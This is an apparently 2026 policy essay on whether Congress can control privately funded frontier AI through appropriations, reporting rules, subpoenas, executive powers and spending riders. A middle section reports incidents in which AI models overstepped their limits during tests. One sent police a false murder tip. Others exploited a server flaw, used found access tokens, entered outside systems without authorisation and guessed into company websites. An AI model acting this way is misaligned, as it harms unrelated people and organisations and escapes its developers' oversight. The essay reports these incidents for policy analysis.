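One senator cannot protect frontier AI indefinitely. Cruz blocked only the shortcut around a normal debate. Thune, the majority leader, could still have scheduled that debate, and Warner would then have needed 60 votes to end it.

House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a floor vote by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Speaker Johnson largely controls which bills the House considers, and after lunch at the White House on 29 September he promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Members can force a vote by petition, but that takes 218 signatures, as many as the votes needed to pass a bill in a full House.

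Trump was also an obstacle. He had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" that month, so sponsors had to expect a veto and might have needed 290 representatives and 67 senators to override it. But his position was not entirely fixed, because he and the companies' leaders acknowledged in a voluntary commitment signed on 29 September that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

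The companies also benefit from the legislative calendar. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### The companies' own pauses

Some frontier training stopped in 2026 because the companies decided to stop it. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), date the start of this halt to 25 September, which may be when the news came out. They also report that OpenAI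 decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

Anthropic's delay is longer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff to work that included alignment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

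These were real setbacks for companies in close competition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No vote in Congress has delayed a frontier model.

Anthropic's six-week delay may still have little effect on the danger. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. The exact figure deserves little confidence because it depends on a model of how AI research progresses, but a small number is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue during the delay.

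A company can also end its pause whenever it likes. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop training, or to resume it on 1 October.

If all the leading companies paused together, the delay would probably be much longer, but an agreement among competitors carries legal risk. Altman matched Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day it appeared. Within about a week, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown.

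## What lawmakers learn when a programme asks for money

Congress would learn about a government AI programme from its funding requests even if it never refused one. Agency officials who want money have to explain what they did with the last appropriation, whether or not any member suspects a problem. A company that raises its own money does not have to give Congress that explanation, so private funding deprives Congress of a source of information as well as a way to stop the work. The information may be easier to regain than the power to stop the work, because a company can report on a project without halting it.

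### What federal agencies report

The president sends Congress a budget request each year, normally in February, and agencies support it with budget justifications explaining what the money is for. The Pentagon's are especially detailed, giving each research programme's purpose, recent accomplishments, plans for the coming year and projected cost for several years after that. Appropriations subcommittees then question officials at hearings and in writing. The officials have good reason to answer, since the same members will write next year's bill.

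Agencies also report changes during the year. The Pentagon customarily asks the armed services and appropriations committees for approval before it moves a large sum from one purpose to another. The committees usually learn of the move this way, but they cannot always stop it. In March 2019 the Pentagon told them it was moving $1 billion to build barriers on the Mexican border. Two House chairmen objected, but the Pentagon moved the money anyway.

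Officials write their own justifications to win money, but the Government Accountability Office provides a check on them. Its auditors have a legal right to see agencies' records and, under many contracts, the contractor's records too. Every year they publish an assessment of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes, including delays and rising costs that the officials in charge might have played down.

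### What they report about secret programmes

Congress learns much less about classified work. The government publishes the total intelligence budget, but the details routinely go only to the intelligence committees and the defence appropriators. Other members can often arrange to read them in a secure room, but they need to know what to look for and cannot publicly discuss what they read.

The Pentagon restricts information about its most sensitive projects, called special access programmes, still further. By law it must report on them to the defence committees every year and give those committees 30 days' notice before starting a new one. But the defence secretary can waive the normal report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. That is at most a dozen people, compared with the seven legislators whom officials told about the atomic bomb in 1944.

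Even the committee that oversees a programme can miss a large expense. In 1994 senators on the intelligence committee complained that nobody had properly told them the cost of a new headquarters for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The complex cost about $300 million. A government review found no intention to mislead Congress, but the office had failed to present the building clearly as a separate item in its budget.

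A government project to build frontier AI would probably be at least partly classified, so it would be unfair to compare private companies only with open programmes such as the Super Collider.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that has not sold shares to the public generally doesn't have to publish its accounts, and OpenAI still does not. Anthropic had to disclose its finances because it wanted to list on a stock exchange. It submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, on 1 June and filed the public version on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). For nearly five months, the regulator could read about the company's finances and who controlled it, but the public could not.

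The filing explains fairly fully who could order the company to stop, which any legislator might ask. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The founders hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which lets them choose the other directors. Other employees receive stock that lets them vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

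*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing also lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A member of Congress worried about AI development running out of human control would want to know about this plan.

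But Mowshowitz also found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Lawyers write a prospectus to warn buyers about threats to their money, so a danger to everybody else matters there mainly if it might affect the share price. The regulator does not vouch for the contents, but buyers can sue over a false statement. An official who writes a misleading budget justification mostly risks hostile questions at a hearing.

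The share sale proposed in the October filing went ahead in November, and Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq exchange. The company must therefore publish quarterly and annual reports, and disclose certain major events within four business days. These duties also generally depend on what matters to investors. If a model damages a stranger's computer without hurting Anthropic's business, shareholders may never hear about it.

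### State laws and voluntary reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closer to what a safety committee would ask for. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of these risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see.

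Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes, for example, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which is not much for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

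New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and allows only 72 hours to report an incident, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Neither state requires a company to report to Congress. California officials can choose to pass incident reports to the federal government.

Companies volunteer much more. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes an account of the model's behaviour, and it publishes a risk report every three to six months. It said in October that it would also publish more frequent reports on individual problems, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). But the company decides what to include, and can change its mind.

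| | Federally funded programme | Privately funded AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Past and projected spending, usually by project | Accounts for the whole company if it is listed; often nothing if it is not |
| Purpose | An explanation for each project before Congress funds it | A general business plan, and a description of each model on release |
| Results | Yearly accomplishments, sometimes checked by auditors | Mostly tests that the company chooses to publish |
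| Accidents | Major security incidents within seven days; others mainly through audits and questions | The gravest within 15 days, to California; most others voluntarily |
| Future plans | Several years of planned work and spending | Large leases and business risks, but seldom plans for particular models |

Public funding helps lawmakers most in learning about a programme's purpose and future plans, because officials have to describe the work before they get the money, whereas a company can finish training a model before any legislator hears that it has begun. Public funding helps less with accidents than one might expect. The seven-day rule comes from a federal information security law and applies only to incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to the country or the public, so an agency would not have to report every embarrassing mistake to Congress within a week.

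### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in or entering personal data but did not forbid submitting forms.

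The tip went into spam and never reached a detective. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic published its report on 9 October.

Most of the delay came before anybody at the company knew:

- From the tip to its discovery: 72 days
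- From its discovery to the notice to police: 9 days
- From the notice to the public report: 2 days

A reporting rule could have shortened only the last 11 of these 83 days. The other 72 were a failure of monitoring.

The same report disclosed more troubling behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens on a state agency's public dashboard and used one to query a database without paying the fee. Some cases involved federal websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the agencies publicly, partly because they had asked it not to.

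If a federal laboratory had been running the same tests with appropriated money, its budget justification would have reached Congress in February, five months before the tip. It might have mentioned tests on live websites, and an alert member might have asked what would stop the model from filling in a form. More likely, it would have described the testing in a sentence or two. The next justification would not arrive until February 2027, four months after Anthropic's voluntary report.

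The seven-day rule would probably not have helped either, because officials could hardly have called a tip in a spam folder a major incident. If they had, Congress would have heard by 5 October, two days before the police did. The break-in at the university's server would have been more likely to qualify, though Anthropic considers that all of these cases had minimal real-world impact.

State laws probably didn't require Anthropic to report the tip. The tip injured nobody, and Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may well fall below California's computing threshold. Few investors would have considered the tip important either. The public seems to have found out because Anthropic chose to publish. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House now requires disclosure. If that requirement rests on the agreement that the companies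 signed there in September, it may be hard to enforce, since Trump described the agreement as "morally binding". The requirement also means that the president learns what went wrong before Congress does.

Federal funding would have mattered most after the news came out. Appropriators could have called the laboratory's director to a hearing, asked which agencies the models had reached, and withheld money for further tests until the monitoring improved. The Philadelphia police could only complain. Congress can still learn about the federal cases by asking the affected agencies, which are publicly funded and have to request money again next year.

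A real case in Britain offers a partial comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately enabled. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Public funding did not prevent a similar accident, but the institute acknowledged it in its own report, published on 4 August.

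Another case suggests that outside inspection may matter more than the source of the money. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents that summer and missed this one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the transcripts of it only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Until then, nobody could have told Congress about the incident, regardless of who funded the work. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, responded to the October disclosures by calling for independent verification, which Congress could require even of a company it does not fund.

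### Subpoenas, reporters and courts

Congress can also demand information from people it does not fund. The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that a Senate committee could compel a private citizen to testify, and a committee can subpoena an AI company's records if it has a valid legislative purpose. Companies are in some ways easier to compel than agencies, because they cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce its subpoenas against companies, under a law that largely excludes executive officials acting in their official capacity.

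The Senate used that law against Backpage, a classified advertising site it was investigating over sex trafficking. A subcommittee issued its first subpoena in July 2015. The company's chief executive resisted, so the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The subcommittee published its findings in January 2017. The investigation succeeded, but it took eighteen months, and AI can change a lot in that time.

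Lawmakers also have to suspect a problem before they issue a subpoena. Members had no reason to ask Anthropic about Philadelphia in August, when the company did not know about it either. The majority party usually controls subpoenas, so a worried minority may be unable to issue one. Lawmakers receive budget justifications every year, even if nobody suspects a problem and whichever party holds the majority.

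Journalists can fill some of the gap. Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to *Bot Mutiny*. Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents. An AI safety group has sued OpenAI because the company's agents allegedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. If the case gets far enough, the group may be able to demand records and question employees under oath. In a suit over a secret federal programme, by contrast, the government could ask the judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets.

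Anyone can now look up who controls Anthropic and how much computing power it has agreed to lease. In 1945, Representative Engel had to threaten an investigation before officials would consider showing him a rough breakdown of the atomic bomb project's costs. Moving frontier AI into a secret government programme could therefore leave most members of Congress knowing less than they do today. An open civilian programme would tell them much more, especially about models nobody had trained yet.

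## How a government directs private capital without supplying it

The third premise of the argument about private money is that the executive can direct that money without any appropriation for the purpose. A president may therefore be able to get something from frontier AI without building it in a secret programme or buying it. If this is right, a funding cutoff leaves the president with much of the influence that Congress meant to take away. Recent cases support the premise only in part. Officials can let companies build things or stop them from selling things with little public spending, but they have found it much harder to make an unwilling company do what they want.

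### Six ways to influence a company

| Method | Example | Appropriation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying money | A Pentagon contract for AI models | The full price |
| Subsidising | A grant or tax credit for a chip plant | The full amount of a grant; none for most tax credits, which need a tax law |
| Guaranteeing | A promise to repay a data centre's lenders | The expected loss |
| Permitting | A lease of federal land, or quick approval of a power line | Officials' pay and expenses |
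| Commanding | An order to serve the military first, or a ban on exports | Officials' pay and expenses, and the price of anything the government buys |
| Persuading | A telephone call from the president | Almost nothing |

A small appropriation can support a very large guarantee. Suppose the government guarantees $10 billion of loans for data centres, expects 5 per cent of them to default, and expects to lose 40 per cent of the money on those that do. It needs an appropriation of roughly

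$10 billion × 0.05 × 0.40 = $200 million.

Congress would be voting on one dollar for every fifty that private lenders put in. Under some programmes the borrower covers even that cost.

The officials who issue permits and orders are usually paid from an appropriation that covers their whole office, so Congress can't stop them from approving private data centres by refusing to fund data centres. It would have to forbid that work specifically, through a spending rider or another law.

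Persuasion costs a government less than any other way of directing private capital. President Trump, for example, hosted the announcement of Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The effect of persuasion is also the hardest to assess, because companies often announce investments they had already planned.

### Data centres on federal land

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", directing agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and the power plants that serve them, and to offer suitable federal land. The next day the Energy Department named four of its sites for these projects, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The Army had paid for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in the 1940s, but companies would pay for the new buildings and computers.

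The order also told the commerce secretary to arrange financial support for qualifying projects. In *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output as possible forms of support. It argues that Congress can require such a programme to go through the appropriations process and attach conditions or prohibitions there. That seems right for grants and guarantees, since an executive order cannot itself provide the money.

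But the permits and the land do not depend on the financial support, and they are probably worth more than that support to a company that can already raise billions. Congress influences them mainly through the environmental and land laws it has passed, which courts can enforce.

A small public share of a project's funding may reduce federal scrutiny. The order directed agencies to presume that financial assistance covering less than half of a project's cost does not give them substantial control over it. A project that an agency does not substantially control is generally not subject to the main federal environmental review.

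### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president direct companies as well as fund them. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III lets the government use loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of things the military needs. The money for Title III comes from a Treasury fund, and Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

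A priority order needs no new appropriation because it changes only which orders a company fills first. If the Pentagon has already budgeted for 10,000 AI chips, an order can get them delivered ahead of Microsoft's, though the Pentagon still has to pay for them. A president can also make one company supply another. In January 2001, Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush used the act, together with a natural gas law, to make suppliers keep selling gas to a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. The utility owed the suppliers for the gas, and the Treasury paid for none of it.

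In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to order companies to tell the government when they planned to train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. The order gave the executive branch part of the information Congress gets from a budget request, and required only some officials' time. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

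Purchases and loans do depend on Congress, but Congress doesn't always use this power. The 2025 tax law put $1 billion into the fund. It passed under a procedure that lets a bare majority of senators spend money but makes it hard for them to attach conditions. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Republicans who drafted the provision had fossil fuel projects in mind, but gave no further direction in it because they feared breaking the rules on budget bills. The Energy Department has since set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. Much as with Expediting Production in 1944, lawmakers provided an appropriation and left nearly every choice to officials.

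Most of the act's powers are temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It let them lapse in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025. They would have expired on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended them to 11 December. In early December they were still in force, but would lapse within days unless Congress acted again.

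An expiry date gives Congress something like the power of the purse, because the president loses the authority if Congress does nothing. In practice it is a weaker check. The stopgap also kept the whole government open, and the Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so hardly any senators were voting on the act itself. A president may also be able to use other laws, as George H. W. Bush did to keep giving military orders priority when the act lapsed before the Gulf War.

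A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April to renew the Defense Production Act until 2031. The bill would let the president issue priority orders only in declared emergencies. But it would also give up some of Congress's control over spending by dropping the rule that Congress must approve some Title III projects above $50 million by law.

It is unclear whether a priority order could make a lab train a model it did not want to train. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a model without the usual restrictions is a new product, and that those restrictions are part of its regular terms of sale.

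The president also needs a statute to command a company. Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Justice William Douglas reasoned that only Congress could authorise the seizure, because the government must pay compensation for it and only Congress can provide the money. If Douglas was right, Congress's control of spending limits even presidential orders that require no immediate spending.

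### The stake in Intel

The government's stake in the chip maker Intel began as CHIPS Act grants, which Intel was supposed to receive as it met construction milestones. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take shares in return for the money. It got 433.3 million shares, about 10 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Grants that Intel had won but not yet received supplied $5.7 billion of this, and a programme to make secure chips for the military supplied the other $3.2 billion.

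Congress did not vote on the purchase, because it had already appropriated the money. Whether the CHIPS Act allows the government to buy shares is debatable, since it expressly provides only for grants, loans and loan guarantees. Congress had never asked for a stake in Intel, and the deal released the company from most of the milestones, which served Congress's purpose.

The stake gives the government limited control because it has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel the following month, but Nvidia's chief executive said the administration had played no part in the deal.

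The Intel share purchase is poor evidence for the third premise, because the executive could not have bought the shares without appropriated money. It is better evidence that Congress can lose control of money after voting for it. The government can now hold the shares for years without asking Congress for anything. If it sells them, the proceeds should go to the Treasury, and officials would need another appropriation to spend them.

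Congress would have less say over shares that a company gave the government in the hope of better treatment, because there would be no purchase for it to refuse. Trump has explored ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the largest ones, according to Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*. Huddleston and DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, object that a government with a financial interest in a company cannot regulate its market neutrally. A Senate defence committee has proposed limits on the Pentagon's stakes, an oversight board and regular briefings, according to Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

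### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance directly tested whether the government could pressure a company without paying it. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop the company's contractual bans on these uses and accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

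Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act against it. As he pointed out, these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. The Pentagon chose to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

At first the government's demands went far beyond its own purchases. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the president and Hegseth banned all defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are defence contractors. If they had fully obeyed such a ban, Anthropic might not have survived.

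The government's lawyers later took a much narrower position. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War.

This kind of presidential pressure does rely on public money. Contractors had reason to obey because they wanted to keep being paid from Pentagon appropriations. But Congress appropriates that money for ships, aircraft and much else, so it could hardly withdraw it just to protect an AI company.

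The government had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August the California court ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and called the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The executive was therefore using a power that Congress had given it, though perhaps few members had foreseen this use.

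Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

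Nine months after Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic was still fighting in court instead of accepting his terms. It could refuse them, just as it could survive a funding cutoff, because the Treasury supplied almost none of its money. Private capital therefore gives a company some protection from the president as well as from Congress. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, which it had to pay.

Anthropic's independence did not help it in every way. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, describing the potential harm as "relatively contained" and limited to one company's finances, according to MeriTalk. The judges gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a conflict.

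The government had more success when it told Anthropic to stop doing something. Huddleston and DeHaven write that in June the administration abruptly imposed export controls on two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic suspended access to both for all users. An export control requires a company to get a licence before it supplies a product abroad. Anthropic could lawfully turn down a contract, but exporting without a required licence can be a crime. The main export control law, passed in 2018, has no expiry date, so Congress would have to pass another law to take the power away.

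### Who would pay for a national AI project

Several researchers have considered what might happen if the government took over more of frontier AI. They disagree about whether it should, and they mostly aim to make doing so less dangerous.

Hastings-Woodhouse's report examines a single project, under direct government control, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of thinking. The report takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts the authority to approve or reject the training of new models. This permit requirement inside a public programme would work faster than an annual budget.

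Hastings-Woodhouse also describes how a president might get central control without nationalisation. The Defense Production Act might let the president compel companies to accept contracts. It might also let the president control the supply of computing power, leaving too little for anyone outside the project to train a frontier model. Whether this would work is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

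*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, increase investment gradually and then absorb the remaining projects. Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. Companies have since raised so much money that cost alone is unlikely to make them join. Security may be a stronger reason, since a RAND study cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that without the government's help, it might be impossible to keep well-resourced states from stealing a model.

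Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the present arrangement will last, because they expect governments to want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both private development and a national project, and they think a national project would lower the risk of misuse but raise the risk of war. These ratings are judgements, but they are a reason not to assume that AI would become safe if Congress could refuse to fund it.

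A state-run project would give Congress such a budget. Taking over half of the four largest builders' $730 billion in annual spending would cost $365 billion a year, more than a third of a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. A project the size of one lab is more plausible. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic was spending about $19 billion a year on computing and infrastructure for research, or 2 per cent of the same defence budget. A president could not take that much from an emergency fund, so Congress would have to appropriate it, though perhaps under a vague heading.

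A partnership might cost the Treasury less, depending on how the partners split the expense. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, with Congress funding leading AI and cloud companies through multiyear contracts. The contracts would use public money, but Congress would lose much of its yearly opportunity to stop the funding.

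If the government controlled AI companies without nationalising them, investors would still bear most of the cost. They would probably resist if government work displaced paying customers, and companies normally expect payment for federal contracts. The Treasury would spend least if a company did the government's work for free.

### A secret model at the lab's expense

Suppose Congress refuses to fund an AI model for planning cyberattacks, and the president then asks the head of a lab to train one secretly at the company's own expense. The lab agrees, perhaps because it hopes to get export licences more easily.

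The training needs no appropriation, because the lab's engineers do the work on its own computers. A $1 billion run would be hard to notice in the accounts of a company that spends $19 billion a year on research. A listed company must keep accurate books, but securities law lets an agency head, acting with the president's authority, excuse it from that duty for national security reasons. The agency must then send the intelligence committees a summary every October, so a few members of Congress might learn of the project some months late.

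Somebody at the Pentagon has to explain what the military wants and test whether the model can do it, and appropriated money pays their salary. Because these officials are already on the payroll, the president needs no new money, but Congress could forbid them to spend any paid time on the project. The lab could not simply lend the Pentagon its own engineers, because agencies generally need legal authority to accept gifts or unpaid services.

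The lab's engineers also need security clearances before they can see classified information. The government pays for the background investigations, and a company cannot buy them for itself. If 200 engineers needed clearances at $6,000 each, the cost would be

200 × $6,000 = $1.2 million.

Congress could refuse to let officials spend even this trivial sum. The president, who has broad authority over access to classified information, might get around the refusal by sharing secrets with uncleared engineers.

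The lab could teach the model a lot about hacking from public sources, though classified records of past operations would probably make it better. Taxpayers have already paid to collect those records, but officials would have to select them and hand them over, and Congress could forbid that too. The lab would then still have a model, though a less capable one.

A lab can also pay for a secure building, but government inspectors must approve it before anyone may keep classified data there. Congress could refuse to pay for the inspection, but the lab could still train the model without classified data in an ordinary data centre, which would not need that approval.

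Congress has the most control over military use of a model, because installing it on military networks, training people to operate it and carrying out its plans all require appropriated money that the lab cannot replace. Even if the lab charged only a dollar, to avoid making a gift, the Pentagon would still have to pay for the people and computers needed to use the model.

The president could try to avoid the military by having the lab's employees carry out the attacks from the company's own servers. This would take hardly any public money. But it would closely resemble the Enterprise, the private organisation that Reagan's officials used to supply the Contras, and the joint congressional committee's reasons for condemning the Enterprise would apply here too. Price would probably also treat the model as a government resource, since the president would control its use. The employees might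 be committing crimes under anti-hacking laws. None of this would matter until someone discovered the operation, though, and the Enterprise became public only after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of its cargo planes.

If the lab refused to help, the president might use the Defense Production Act to order it to train the model. The lab could challenge the order, or obey and sue for compensation. If it won compensation, the money could come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that pays court awards against the government. The Treasury might then pay, without another vote in Congress, for the model that Congress had refused to fund.

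## How spending riders can block privately funded activity

A privately funded AI company may still need approval from officials whom Congress pays. If Congress forbids those officials to spend money on granting approval, the company can't use its own money to get around the ban. This is the strongest reply to the argument that private money has put frontier AI beyond the power of the purse. Congress has used such spending bans against privately funded biotechnology for more than ten years.

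### The embryo rider

No federal statute makes it illegal to edit the genes of a human embryo. Stanford law professor Hank Greely made this point in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, and added that the Food and Drug Administration has jurisdiction only once somebody puts the embryo into a person. The law then treats the work as a trial of a new medical product, which needs the agency's permission.

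Since fiscal year 2016, a spending rider has prevented the FDA from giving that permission. The version in *H.R. 5371*, the spending law for fiscal year 2026, bars the agency from using its funds to "notify a sponsor or otherwise acknowledge receipt" of an application for research on embryos "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". It also provides that any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received" and that the permission "may not go into effect".

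The second sentence matters because a company may normally begin a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the FDA to spend money on these applications, nobody at the agency could have objected, and the trial might have become legal after 30 days. Because the law treats the application as never received, the 30 days never start.

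The rider blocks privately funded trials because drug law requires the FDA's permission for a trial, whoever pays for it. From 1985 to 2019, the National Institutes of Health's advisory committee on genetic research had a similar stated policy of not considering proposals to make inherited changes. But that policy did not prohibit privately funded work, as Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021) explain in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Walters and colleagues conclude that the rider's net effect is to ban any attempt at genome editing for reproduction in the United States.

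The ban also blocks trials of mitochondrial replacement, which was not its original target. This treatment combines a mother's nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, so that her child does not inherit certain diseases. In February 2016 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded that careful trials could be ethical. The FDA replied that the budget law did not allow them, according to *Overcoming bioethical, legal, and hereditary barriers to mitochondrial replacement therapy*. Doctors in Britain, where the treatment is legal, have since used it.

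Investors would pay for embryo editing. The San Francisco company Preventive has raised $30 million from backers including OpenAI's Sam Altman, and has reportedly considered running tests in the United Arab Emirates, according to The Independent. The founder of another company, Origin Genomics, has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal bar (Center for Genetics and Society, *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*). That looks doubtful, because a state cannot waive a federal requirement. In September, Origin was still trying to show that its technology was safe (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). The rider has kept edited embryos out of lawful American trials, but it has not stopped private laboratory work and may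 be sending the trials abroad.

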